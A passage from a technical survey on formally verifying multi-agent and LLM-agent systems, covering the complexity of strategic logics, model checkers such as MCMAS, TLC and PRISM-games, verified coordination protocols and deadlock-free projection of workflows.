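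Alur and colleagues proved that checking a formula against a model takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. That is about as fast as a check can be, but the number of transitions may be enormous. If twenty carriers each choose one of ten bids at the same moment, a single state has 10²⁰ combinations of moves. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, worked out the complexity when the number of agents is not fixed in advance. The problem is then at least as hard as choosing the winners among bids for bundles.

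### Goals with more parts

In ATL, a group's goal can contain only one temporal operator, but "If every carrier eventually bids, the buyer eventually announces a result" has four. A richer logic, ATL*, allows any combination of temporal operators. Alur and colleagues proved that checking an ATL* formula of length ℓ can take time doubly exponential in ℓ, on the order of 2^(2^ℓ), which is about 4 billion for ℓ = 5 and about 10^308 for ℓ = 10.

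The extra computation comes from keeping track of the past. Whether the buyer has to announce a result now depends on which carriers have already bid, so the program has to track every fact about the history that could still matter to the goal. For the worst formulas, the number of combinations of these facts is doubly exponential. But for any fixed formula, the time is only polynomial in the size of the model. Specifications are often short and models are large, so the doubly exponential bound may matter less in practice than it seems to.

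Neither logic can express that a set of strategies is an equilibrium. A formula for this has to hold some agents' strategies fixed while one agent tries alternatives, but each new ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ in ATL* discards the strategies chosen before. Strategy Logic solves this by naming strategies. A formula can express that there is a strategy x such that for every strategy y, if A uses x and B uses y, some goal is met. It can also assign the same x to two agents, as when two carriers run copies of one program.

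Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011) proved in *Reasoning About Strategies* that checking Strategy Logic formulas has non-elementary complexity. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" can add another exponential, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height is enough for all formulas. This is because in "for every strategy of A there is a strategy of B", B's strategy may depend on A's entire strategy, including what A would do in situations that never arise. A real agent can react only to what A has done. Mogavero and colleagues also showed that when a formula deals with one goal at a time, B never needs the extra knowledge, and the complexity drops to that of ATL*. This result does not cover equilibria, which compare several agents' goals.

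### When agents see different things

Everything so far assumed that all agents see the whole state. In a sealed-bid auction, and in almost any dealing between agents with different owners, agents see only part of it, which is called having imperfect information. If the agents in a group have imperfect information and remember everything they have seen, checking ATL is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every model and formula. Alur and colleagues announced this result, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) contains the first published proof.

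Dima and Ţiplea's proof uses Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever stop. They construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly when a given machine never stops. A third agent chooses which square of the tape, or which gap between two squares, a play of the game is about. Agents 1 and 2 must make the moves that match what the machine does there, and any other move leads to the error state.

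Agent 1 cannot tell certain squares from the gap to their right, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap from the next square, so each has to act the same way in both situations. When the machine moves right, the correct move for one square forces a matching move for the gap, which forces a matching move for the next square. The two agents thus carry out the machine's whole computation, although each sees only a single yes-or-no fact at any time. The formula being checked, "agents 1 and 2 can keep the system out of the error state", is very simple, and the strategies the agents need are easy to compute. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that imperfect information is the main source of the undecidability.

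Designing agents, like checking them, is computationally out of reach in general. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, showed that no general method can take a specification and a plan of which processors are connected, and produce a program for each processor so that together they meet the specification for all possible inputs. This is true even for two processors that each receive their own input and do not communicate.

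Planning for several agents is hard even when they have no conflicting interests and face a deadline. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies planning over a limited number of steps, with chance events and one reward that all agents share. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for a single agent that sees the whole state. For a single agent with partial information, it is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods take exponential time. For two or more agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time solution, and the best possible method probably takes doubly exponential time.

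In the hard case that Bernstein and colleagues construct, two agents are questioned separately about a plan for tiling a square floor. Each agent is shown a randomly chosen position on the floor and names a type of tile for it. The agents lose a point if their two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the entire floor. For a floor about a million tiles wide, 80 coin flips are enough to pick both positions, but the agents' plan has to cover a trillion tiles.

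Side by side, the results show where the jump in cost occurs.

| Problem | What the agents see | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | Everything | Linear in the number of transitions |
| ATL* | Everything | Doubly exponential in the formula, polynomial in the model |
| Strategy Logic | Everything | Non-elementary in the formula, polynomial in the model |
| ATL, each agent acting alone | Part of the state | Exponential in the model |
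| Planning for two agents over limited time | Different parts of the state | Probably doubly exponential in the model |
| ATL, agents acting as a group | Different parts of the state | Undecidable |

As long as the agents see everything, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model, however demanding the logic. A program can work backwards and decide one state at a time. An agent with private information must make the same move in all situations it can't tell apart, so the program has to decide those situations together. With one such agent, it can track the set of states the agent considers possible. A model with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, a large but finite number. With two agents, A's best move depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen and on what B can work out about A. If each knows something the other doesn't, this regress may never end.

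Finkbeiner and Schewe showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that Pnueli and Rosner's problem is undecidable if and only if the system contains an information fork, meaning two processes that each receive information from outside which the other cannot fully deduce. Two agents with private instructions from different principals form a fork. If one of them also receives a copy of the other's instructions, the fork disappears. A chain of processes where each passes information to the next also has no fork, because those further up the chain can predict what those further down will do. A program can detect forks quickly, and a designer can sometimes remove one by choosing the program of a single process in advance.

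The same pattern appears in ATL. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that checking becomes decidable again if the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next, even if the ranking changes over time. They note that some form of hierarchy seems to be present in every decidable case. A decidable problem can still take a great deal of computation, and synthesis for hierarchical systems has non-elementary complexity, according to *Synthesizing distributed systems*. A firm could rank its own agents this way, but competing firms could not, because a carrier would have to show its rivals the costs that its sealed bid is meant to hide.

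### What a worst case leaves open

An undecidability result means that every checking program fails on some system, but a particular system may still be easy to check. The hard systems in these proofs are unusual ones whose agents simulate a computer or encode a tiling problem.

Checking the delivery auction is decidable because the number of steps and the number of possible bids are both limited. Each agent therefore has finitely many strategies, and a program can in principle try them all. Berthon and colleagues point out that checking is also decidable for agents with no memory, and that the case of bounded memory reduces to this one. A language model with room for 100,000 tokens has bounded memory, unless it can also store notes elsewhere. But with 10^470,000 possible inputs, decidability is of no practical help to a verifier.

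The difficulty also depends on the question being asked. Whether a buyer can protect itself against all the carriers is a question about one agent, so it falls in the decidable part of the table. Deciding whether two carriers with different information can coordinate is much harder. Whatever the worst case, 8,000 joint states are few enough to search, so the tools for small protocols described in the next section do find real errors. These tools need either a fixed number of agents or a special argument that extends the result to any number.

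### Checking only the equilibria

A model checker considers many runs that no sensible agent would choose, such as one in which C bids 1 for a job that costs it 9. Rational verification checks a property only over the runs that can result when the agents pursue their own goals, usually those that come from an equilibrium.

This can expose problems that a theorem about dominant strategies does not rule out. In the delivery auction, for example, A is the cheapest carrier but does not win in every equilibrium. Suppose A bids 10, B bids 3 and C bids 9. B wins and receives 9 for work that costs it 6. A could win only by bidding below 3, and would then receive 3 for work that costs it 4. No agent gains by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though A could do the job for less than B. Strategy-proofness does not rule it out, because honest bidding would have been just as good for A,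 but not better.

To decide whether a run belongs to an equilibrium, a program must check, for each agent, whether the others could stop it from gaining by deviating. This is again a question about what a group can bring about. If the agents' goals can be any temporal formula, the question is in ATL*, and answering it takes the doubly exponential time described above. The fast backward search for ATL is enough when each agent's goal is only to reach one of certain states.

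*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) studies the second kind of goal, but each agent also wants to reach its target at the lowest cost. The system under test fixes its strategy first and the other agents respond. Checking that the system does well in every resulting equilibrium is coNP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a given run violates the property, but finding such a run may take exponential time. The run can also be exponentially long, so part of the proof shows that a compressed description of it always suffices.

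Bruyère and colleagues treat a group of agents that make deals with one another as one player, which accepts any outcome that cannot be improved for one member without making another worse off. This fits colluding carriers better than an equilibrium does, but checking a given strategy for the system then moves to a class believed to be harder (Π₂ᵖ), and to PSPACE if the check has to cover a whole family of strategies. Finding a good strategy for the system becomes undecidable if costs can be negative.

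Rational verification also requires the verifier to know the agents' goals. Bruyère and colleagues argue that it is often easier to identify the goals of a robot or a person than to model their behaviour in detail. That is plausible for a warehouse robot, but less so for a carrier's agent whose principal has privately told it to win a particular customer at any price.

### Checking one agent at a time

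The main way to avoid state explosion is to check agents separately instead of building the joint state space. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each agent has a contract that states what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. A carrier's contract might be that, if the buyer announces a job and a deadline, the carrier sends at most one bid, a single number. The buyer's might be that, if no carrier sends more than one bid, the buyer never announces two winners. A program checks each agent against its own contract, then checks that the contracts fit together. For twenty agents with 20 local states each, it checks 400 states, plus any that the assumptions add, instead of about 10²⁶.

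Circular dependencies between contracts are usually harmless for safety properties. If every agent keeps its contract as long as nobody has broken theirs yet, no agent can be the first to break one. This reasoning fails for liveness properties. Suppose A's contract is to bid eventually if B does, and B's is to bid eventually if A does. If neither ever bids, both have kept their contracts, but the auction is in the deadlock described in the first section.

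Some guarantees need no assumptions about the other agents. Alur and colleagues note that if the buyer on its own satisfies ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ ◇ announced, then so does every larger system that contains it, because the formula already allows for anything the other agents might do. The claim that some run leads to an announcement may not hold in the larger system, since the added agents might prevent that run.

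A verifier can use an ordinary program's code to prove that it meets its contract. A language-model agent instead has a prompt and billions of numerical weights, and a verifier can't tell from these which inputs lead to which messages. An instruction to "bid sensibly and only once" describes what the principal wants but doesn't guarantee that the agent will do it. Testing the agent on a million requests would cover only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

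*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying and verifying the plans of language-model agents, describes contracts between such agents as an open challenge and calls the step from one agent to several "a change in complexity class". Even without questions about strategies, combining several finite-state agents raises the complexity of standard checks from polynomial to PSPACE-complete in the size of the agents' descriptions. The survey then traces the rise in complexity through ATL and ATL* to undecidability. It rightly treats imperfect information as the realistic case, because language-model agents do not see one another's reasoning. But the undecidability applies to groups that have to coordinate with unlimited memory, and many useful questions concern a single agent's protection against the rest.

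Only two of the 38 studies verified systems with several agents, one for robots in a factory and one for the protocols through which agents call tools. Both merged the whole system into a single automaton, and neither checked what any agent or group could bring about. The count may be slightly low, as a later check found 11 relevant papers that the search had missed. Even for single agents, the verified plans had only 5 to 30 actions. One tool checked fixed workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but most agents in use choose each step as they go, so there is no finished graph to check.

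Language models could help to write the contracts, but their translations can be grammatically valid and still have the wrong meaning. In one benchmark cited in the survey, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The result was grammatically valid 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning 24.8 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a model checker cannot detect when a valid translation has the wrong meaning.

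A more modest option is to apply the contract to a short conventional program, rather than to the language model. The program sits between the carrier's agent and the buyer and discards every message except the first valid number sent before the deadline. A verifier can prove that it never lets a second bid through, whatever the language model produces. The guarantee covers the bid's form and timing, which the program can check, but not whether the number depends on the carrier's cost.

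## Exhaustive checking of small coordination protocols

When a protocol has few enough states, a model checker can visit all of them. Suppose two carriers, A and B, load parcels at the same depot. Each needs the loading dock and the only forklift, and gives both back when its van is full. A takes the dock and then the forklift, while B takes them in the opposite order.

A state describes the whole system at one moment. Here one number per carrier is enough: 0 if it holds nothing, 1 if it holds its first item, 2 if it holds both, and 3 if it has finished. A transition is a single step by one carrier. The checker then works as follows:

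1. It puts the starting state, (0, 0), on a list.
2. It takes a state off the list, compares it with the specification and works out every transition that can happen next.
3. It adds any state it has not seen before to the list, with a note of where it came from.
4. It stops when it finds a violation or when the list is empty.

From (0, 0) the carriers can reach (1, 0) and (0, 1), and from those (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). In (1, 1), A holds the dock and waits for the forklift, and B holds the forklift and waits for the dock. No transition leaves this state, so it is a deadlock. The checker traces the recorded steps back to the start and returns a counterexample: A takes the dock, then B takes the forklift. No shorter run leads to the deadlock, because the checker explores states in order of their distance from the start.

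If both carriers take the dock first, the model has 12 reachable states. The only one with no possible next step is (3, 3), where both have finished, which proves that the new protocol cannot deadlock. Tests might have missed the original fault, because if A usually arrives half an hour before B, the depot could run for months without a problem. The fault depends on the interleaving, the order in which different agents' steps occur, and the search covers every interleaving.

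If a carrier that can't get its second item puts down the first and tries again, the deadlock disappears, but A and B could pick things up and put them down forever. This is called a livelock. The endless repetition is the error, though each state looks harmless. A counterexample to a liveness property is therefore usually a path that ends in a loop, and the checker has to search for loops as well as bad states.

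Many checkers use binary decision diagrams, which represent whole sets of states in compressed form, instead of storing states one by one. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) note in *MCMAS* that such techniques have made it possible to check systems with 10²⁵ states and more. The compression relies on regularities in the model, so the number of states is only a rough guide to how hard the model is to check.

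### Knowledge, strategies and chance

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems. The user lists each agent's local states, the actions available in each state, and how the agent's state changes once all agents have acted. The user can then specify what a group of agents can bring about, using the ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ formulas of ATL, and what an agent knows. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one.

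In the delivery auction, a designer might want to ensure that B cannot know A's bid before the deadline. To check whether B can know that A bid 4, MCMAS first collects the states in which A did not bid 4, then adds every state that B cannot tell apart from one of these. In any remaining state, B knows that A bid 4. This check can reveal leaks that involve no message about the bid. For example, if the buyer extends the deadline only when the bids so far are high, B learns something about those bids from the extension.

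MCMAS avoids the undecidability described in the last section by giving agents no memory beyond their current local state. By default, it lets an agent act differently in two situations that look the same to it, although the agent could only guess which one it was in. Lomuscio and colleagues consider it more meaningful to require the same action in both. MCMAS can enforce this, but it must then check every way of assigning actions to the agents' local states.

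Even a small model can take much longer to check when agents have limited information. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) extends MCMAS so that agents can differ in what they see and remember. In one experiment, three workers play a game about castles, in a model of at most about half a million states. Checking one property took 18 seconds when all agents had full information and memory, but more than two hours when one worker lacked both. When a different worker lacked both, the check took 31 seconds, and the answer changed from yes to no.

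Other tools handle the richer logics. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) can check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, but the size of its decision diagrams limits it. Full ATL\* had no dedicated tool until 2025, when Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli released one in *ATL\*AS*. In their experiments, checking was considerably faster when every run ended after finitely many steps, as in an auction with a deadline.

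PRISM-games adds probabilities and payoffs. A user can ask whether the buyer has a strategy for announcing a result with probability at least 0.99, whatever the carriers do. If the network loses one message in ten and the buyer may send its announcement twice, such a strategy exists, because both copies are lost only one time in a hundred. For larger models, the tool starts from the states where the goal is met and repeatedly updates the best probability that the buyer can secure from every other state. It computes expected costs and rewards in a similar way.

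One of its best-known case studies, by Chen, Forejt and colleagues in 2012, concerns households that share a small electricity grid. Under the protocol, a household may start an appliance freely while power is cheap. When power is expensive, it starts the appliance only with a certain probability, which spreads out demand. The model for seven households had about six million states. The check showed that a household gains by ignoring the rule and starting its appliances at once. The researchers then let the grid's manager cancel a job when the price passed a limit, which removed most of the incentive to do so. Model checking can therefore settle whether participants benefit from following the rules, a question from mechanism design, but only for the particular numbers in the model.

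Nobody knows in advance how likely a language-model agent is to behave in a given way. *AgentGuard* (2025) estimates these probabilities by observing the agent's inputs and outputs, and updates a probabilistic model of the agent while it runs. A checker then computes the probability of failure from that model. The probabilities of rare mistakes are the hardest to estimate this way, because those mistakes may not have happened yet.

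### Protocols drafted by a language model

Someone has to write a protocol before a tool can check it. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, gave this job to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. It receives a task description that names the participants and the resources they share, but not who should wait for whom. The process has four stages:

1. The language model lists the agents, the locks that give one agent at a time the use of a resource, and the channels between agents, with the messages allowed on each.
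2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary pseudocode. Where an agent will have to make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft, the PlusCal code includes every option.
3. A translator converts the steps into TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, then searches all interleavings and all options.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model gets the counterexample and revises the steps, and TLC searches again.

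TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock at the same time and that no deadlock can occur. It also checks that agents leave no messages unread and release their locks before they finish.

In one task, seven agents produce a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. In the first draft of the protocol, the analyst stopped after serving each researcher once. TLC found a run of 97 steps in which the reviewer sends back one researcher's section and the researcher asks the analyst for new data. The analyst has already stopped, so the researcher waits for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired version, the analyst keeps working until every researcher reports being done. The reviewer had a similar fault, and after a second repair TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

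Xia and colleagues wrote 48 such tasks, with 3 to 7 agents each. All of them passed within four repairs. Thirty passed at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The nine tasks that involved only locks all passed at the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a textbook solution. Deadlocks led to 20 of the 29 repairs. No final check took longer than a minute, and a finished protocol took ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

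To find out whether the protocols help in practice, Xia and colleagues ran 3,456 simulations with two weaker language models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, as the agents. Some runs included one or two deliberate faults, such as a tool that fails. The simulations compared four arrangements. In one, each agent had its steps from the verified protocol in its prompt, and a runtime monitor, a program that inspects each action, blocked any message or lock request that the protocol did not list. Another used the same kind of prompts without this monitoring. In a third, a mediator handled all locks and messages for the agents. In the last, the agents had no protocol and coordinated in a chat room. With gpt-5-mini, each arrangement had 432 runs:

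| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but completed far fewer tasks than the monitor, because it could not adapt when a tool failed. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points for the other two.

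These figures are better evidence about enforcement than about verification, since three of the four arrangements relied on the protocol. Xia and colleagues tested verification itself in a separate experiment. For 15 tasks, they compared a protocol that had passed TLC with one that had failed, using the same monitor for both. Over 270 runs, the rate of deadlock and livelock was 31.1 percent with the failed protocols and 14.1 percent with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 percent.

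In one of these tasks, the failed protocol allowed a developer to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent to hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of its nine runs deadlocked, so a tester might have approved it. But when the simulation contained two faults, it met only 70.8 percent of its objectives, while the verified protocol met all of them.

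### Why verified protocols still got stuck

TLC had proved that the protocols could not deadlock, yet even with the monitor, 8.8 percent of the gpt-5-mini runs deadlocked. Xia and colleagues attribute these remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps in the wrong order. The monitor checks whether a message is permitted, but not whether it is sent at the right time, so an agent can take two permitted locks in the order that the verified protocol was meant to prevent. A monitor that also tracked each agent's position in the protocol could block this, and Xia and colleagues suggest building one.

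The proof did not cover livelock, because TLC checked no liveness properties. This omission was deliberate, since a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft repeatedly, and requiring every run to end would exclude sensible protocols.

The checks also limited each channel to three unread messages, while the real channels have no limit. TLC reports an error if a queue grows longer, so agents that follow a protocol that passes the check never need a longer one. An agent that departs from the protocol and sends the same request five times puts the system in a state that TLC never examined. Checks of four hard tasks with queue limits of five and seven found nothing new, and a fifth task ran past the five-minute time limit at every queue limit.

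A few protocols also passed in a simplified form. Five of the 29 repairs followed a search that took too long, and these repairs shortened the queues or simplified how agents retry after a failure. The simulated agents kept the full retry behaviour, so their runs included situations missing from the model. In the experiment with 15 tasks, verification helped less where the failed protocol had run out of time than where it had deadlocked.

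Splitting the work among several agents was also optional. Running the tasks in sequence with a single agent took about three times as long, but it cost roughly half as much per run and made deadlock between agents impossible.

### Language models inside fixed workflows

The PlusCal code lists every option, so TLC doesn't have to predict what a language model will decide. Other tools apply the same idea to workflows that developers have already written. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph from the code of four popular agent frameworks. Each node is a step, such as a call to a language model or an approval by a person, and each edge is a possible next step. In one example, a developer of an email assistant adds a step that drafts replies to normal emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still go out, so testing with one would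 not reveal the mistake, but the tool reports the path that leads to the dead end.

The tool can also check rules about the order of steps. It combines the graph with a small automaton that tracks whether a run has broken the rule, and searches all combinations. The search covers every path in the graph, including some that the real agent would never take, so it can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they had written themselves. They had planted structural faults in five of the workflows, and the tool found them all. The test provides little evidence of how common such faults are in practice.

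One of the example rules shows that the specification problem remains. It is meant to ensure that a person approves each software deployment, but it only requires an approval between one deployment and the next, so the first deployment can go ahead without one. The check also doesn't cover what the language model writes, so a workflow can pass through the approval step and then send an email full of errors. If the framework lets agents change the graph while it runs, the result no longer applies until someone repeats the check.

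*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also treats the language model as an unpredictable choice within a finite system, and provides 23 templates for rules about memory, tools and human approval. Its best-performing component checks recordings of completed runs, so it can show that a particular run broke a rule but cannot prove that every possible run will follow the rules. On 15 artificial scenarios, this component missed 2 violations and a much simpler method that checks each action separately missed 3, a difference that was not statistically significant. An assume-guarantee version, which checked components separately and combined the results, missed 11. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

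Many agents coordinate through shared data instead of messages. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models agents that read from a shared memory, spend seconds or minutes generating a response, and then write the result. In one example, a flight-booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it is drafting the reservation, the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent books the 14th, although no component has malfunctioned.

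Using TLC, Khan found counterexamples for four such anomalies:

- An agent acts on data that changed while it was generating its response.
- An agent calls a tool that has disappeared since the agent planned the call.
- An agent's work rests on an earlier operation that the system has since cancelled.
- An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one intended.

Every counterexample needed at most two agents, two memory cells and four operations. Databases have long had similar problems and standard remedies, but a database can undo a transaction, while an agent cannot take back an email. Locking the data while an agent works prevents the booking error, at 1.6 to 2.3 times the usual cost in the most affected workload. Khan also tested a method with less overhead, which lets agents work without locks and discards a result if its data has since changed. It used about 8 percent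 more tokens in one workload and added no measurable overhead in the others.

The model has a single shared memory with no copies, so it does not cover agents that read different copies of the same data. It also can't be used to determine whether outdated data affected an agent's decision. In Khan's measurements, fresh data would have changed the decision in anywhere from none to all of the flagged cases, depending on the agent's role.

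### Any number of agents

Khan's counterexamples remain valid in larger systems, because the additional agents can do nothing. But a search that finds no errors in a small system does not rule out errors in a larger one. One of Khan's searches covered all 9.35 million states of a system with two agents, yet errors could still appear with three. This is a limitation for public marketplaces, where no one can know how many agents will take part.

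Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every number of agents at once. One method is to find a cutoff, a number such that if the property holds for systems up to that size, it holds for all larger ones. Suppose any number of identical carriers share one loading dock, and no two may use it at the same time. Suppose also that a system with 50 carriers breaks this rule, with carriers 7 and 31 at the dock together. If the other 48 carriers can affect these two only by making them wait, then carriers 7 and 31 can still take all their own steps when the others' steps are removed. The remaining steps form a run of a two-carrier system that breaks the rule. The cutoff is therefore two, and checking two carriers proves the rule for any number.

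The argument fails if agents need one another's help. If a carrier may enter only after another has signalled that the dock is clear, deleting the second carrier also removes the signal. Some errors also need a minimum number of agents. For example, three carriers deadlock if each holds one tool and waits for the next carrier's tool, and no two of them could produce this deadlock on their own.

No method can find a cutoff for every system, since many have none. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that checking a property for every number of agents is undecidable in general, again because agents can simulate a computer. If each agent stores one square of a Turing machine's tape, n agents can simulate the machine for as long as it needs no more than n squares. A model checker can search all the states for any fixed n. But checking that the machine never stops, however many agents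 there are, would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio identified classes of multi-agent systems for which the problem is easier. In these systems, agents with the same role follow the same template, and agents interact with one another and with a shared environment in restricted ways. For three such classes, they found procedures that look for a cutoff. Any cutoff a procedure returns is correct, and for one of the classes the procedure always finds a cutoff.

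The approach suits robot swarms, where many identical robots follow simple rules, for example to stay within radio range of one another. Since the robots are interchangeable, a checker can count how many are in each state and ignore which ones they are. For 20 robots with 20 local states each, this reduces about 10²⁶ joint states to about 69 billion. If the checker records only which local states are occupied, about a million combinations remain, whatever the size of the swarm. That is enough to prove that no robot ever enters a forbidden state, but not that two carriers never share a dock, because the record is the same for one carrier as for two.

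In an open system, agents can also join and leave during a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues showed in 2019 that verification is undecidable for these systems in general. They found one class for which it is decidable, and another for which a procedure may not reach an answer, but any answer it reaches is correct. *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, a page by the research group at Imperial College London, offers MCMAS-P for systems with an unbounded number of agents and MCMAS-OP for open systems, and describes both tools as experimental.

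Competing carriers' agents are different programs, but they all behave alike in a model where each agent may send any message the protocol permits, because the model leaves out how each agent chooses its messages. A cutoff could then cover a market with any number of bidders, provided the property being checked does not depend on the bidders' preferences.

### Restricting what agents learn

So far the agents' possible actions were fixed before the check. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and their behaviour keeps changing as they learn. In 2021, Riley, Calinescu and colleagues proposed assured multi-agent reinforcement learning, a way to apply model checking to such agents.

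Suppose two robots must patrol a building without running out of power. An engineer writes an abstract model, which might record only the room each robot is in and whether its battery is high or low. A probabilistic model checker then looks for a plan that meets the requirements in this model, such as a 95 percent chance that both robots return to their chargers. The robots learn in the full environment, choosing only actions that fit the plan. The plan determines which rooms they enter and when they recharge, leaving them to learn details such as how to cross a room quickly.

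Riley and colleagues demonstrated the method on a patrolling problem with a small team of robots. The abstract model is subject to state explosion like any other. Its probabilities also have to be right. If the robots learn a faster way of crossing rooms that uses more power than the engineer assumed, the 95 percent figure no longer holds, even if they follow the plan exactly.

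## Protocol languages that rule out deadlock by design

Xia and colleagues, whose work the last section described, had a language model draft a protocol and then used a model checker to find and repair its errors. Many such errors come from separately writing programs that have to work together. For example, a buyer's program may wait for a bid while the carrier's program waits for the buyer to confirm the job, even though neither program looks wrong on its own.

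The alternative is to write one description of the whole interaction and let a tool derive each agent's program from it, a step called projection. The line "the carrier sends its bid to the buyer" becomes a send in the carrier's program and a receive in the buyer's, so every send has a matching receive. The derived programs also all keep the order of the lines in the description. At any moment, the agents named in the earliest incomplete line have finished everything before it, so nothing stops them from carrying it out, and no two agents can each be waiting for the other.

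This argument works for a plain list of messages. Branches are harder, because an agent that took no part in a decision may not know which branch the others are in.

Two lines of research use projection. In choreographic programming, the global description is a program, and a tool turns it into one program per participant. In multiparty session types, the description is a type that lists who sends what kind of data to whom. Projection gives each participant a local type, and a type checker verifies that participant's program against it. Session types reject some descriptions with branches. Typically, an agent that isn't told which branch was chosen must behave consistently in all of them. A programmer can rewrite a description until it passes, but this is hard for a language model that writes workflows while the system runs.

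### One workflow, several programs

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, designed a language in which projection always works. Message sequence charts are a standard way of drawing protocols, with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. A workflow in the language is either empty or built from five constructs:

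| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| msg A(x) → B(y) | A sends x to B, which stores it as y |
| act A: y = f(x) | A computes y from x |
| P₁ ; P₂ | P₁, followed by P₂ |
| if c@B then P₁ else P₂ | B chooses a branch by testing condition c |
| while c@B do P₁ exit P₂ | B decides before each round whether to repeat P₁ or leave through P₂ |

The function f can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a decision by a person. These actions are opaque, meaning that the workflow specifies their input and output types, such as text or a yes-or-no value, but not how they produce the result. Every branch and loop names the agent that decides, and the condition may use only that agent's own data. In a sequence P₁ ; P₂, each agent moves on to P₂ as soon as it finishes its own part of P₁, without waiting for the others.

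In the main example, a Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the Planner sends it to a human Reviewer, who sends a critique to an Orchestrator. If not, the Planner records that it skipped the review. Either way, the Planner then sends the plan to an Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator writes a summary from the result and any critique.

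Suppose a programmer wrote the four programs by hand and had each agent poll its channels, processing whichever message arrived first. The Executor may finish before the Reviewer has opened the plan. The Orchestrator then has a result but no critique, and it can't tell whether the Planner skipped the review or the critique is still on its way. If it waits, it will wait forever when there was no review, and if it carries on, it may write the summary before a critique arrives. In a run with a review, the workflow requires the Orchestrator to process the critique before the result, so once it has processed the result first, no continuation of that run can match the workflow.

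Projection prevents this by adding control messages. When the Planner decides, it sends its decision to every other agent that appears in either branch, here the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. The derived programs are as follows.

| Agent | Program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide. If it needs review, send "true" to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator, then send the Reviewer the plan. Otherwise, send "false" to both and record that there was no review. Then send the plan to the Executor. |
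| Reviewer | Wait for the Planner's decision. If it is "true", receive the plan, review it and send the critique to the Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the Planner's decision. If it is "true", receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

The Orchestrator can now determine whether to expect a critique. Control messages carry a reserved tag, so an agent can always distinguish them from ordinary messages.

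Some signal of this kind is unavoidable in general. Bollig and colleagues describe a loop that continues as long as agent A tosses heads, in which agent B has to take one step per round. B can't learn the number of rounds from any other message, so A has to send it a signal each time. This adds one control message to each participating agent for every decision and every round of a loop.

### What the theorem covers

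Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs do exactly what the workflow describes, apart from the control messages. Every run of the workflow corresponds to a run of the programs, and every complete run of the programs corresponds to a run of the workflow. They also prove that the programs cannot deadlock, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. The only condition is that the workflow is well typed, which mainly means that senders and receivers agree on the number and types of the values in each message. The proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a mathematical proof, has verified all the results.

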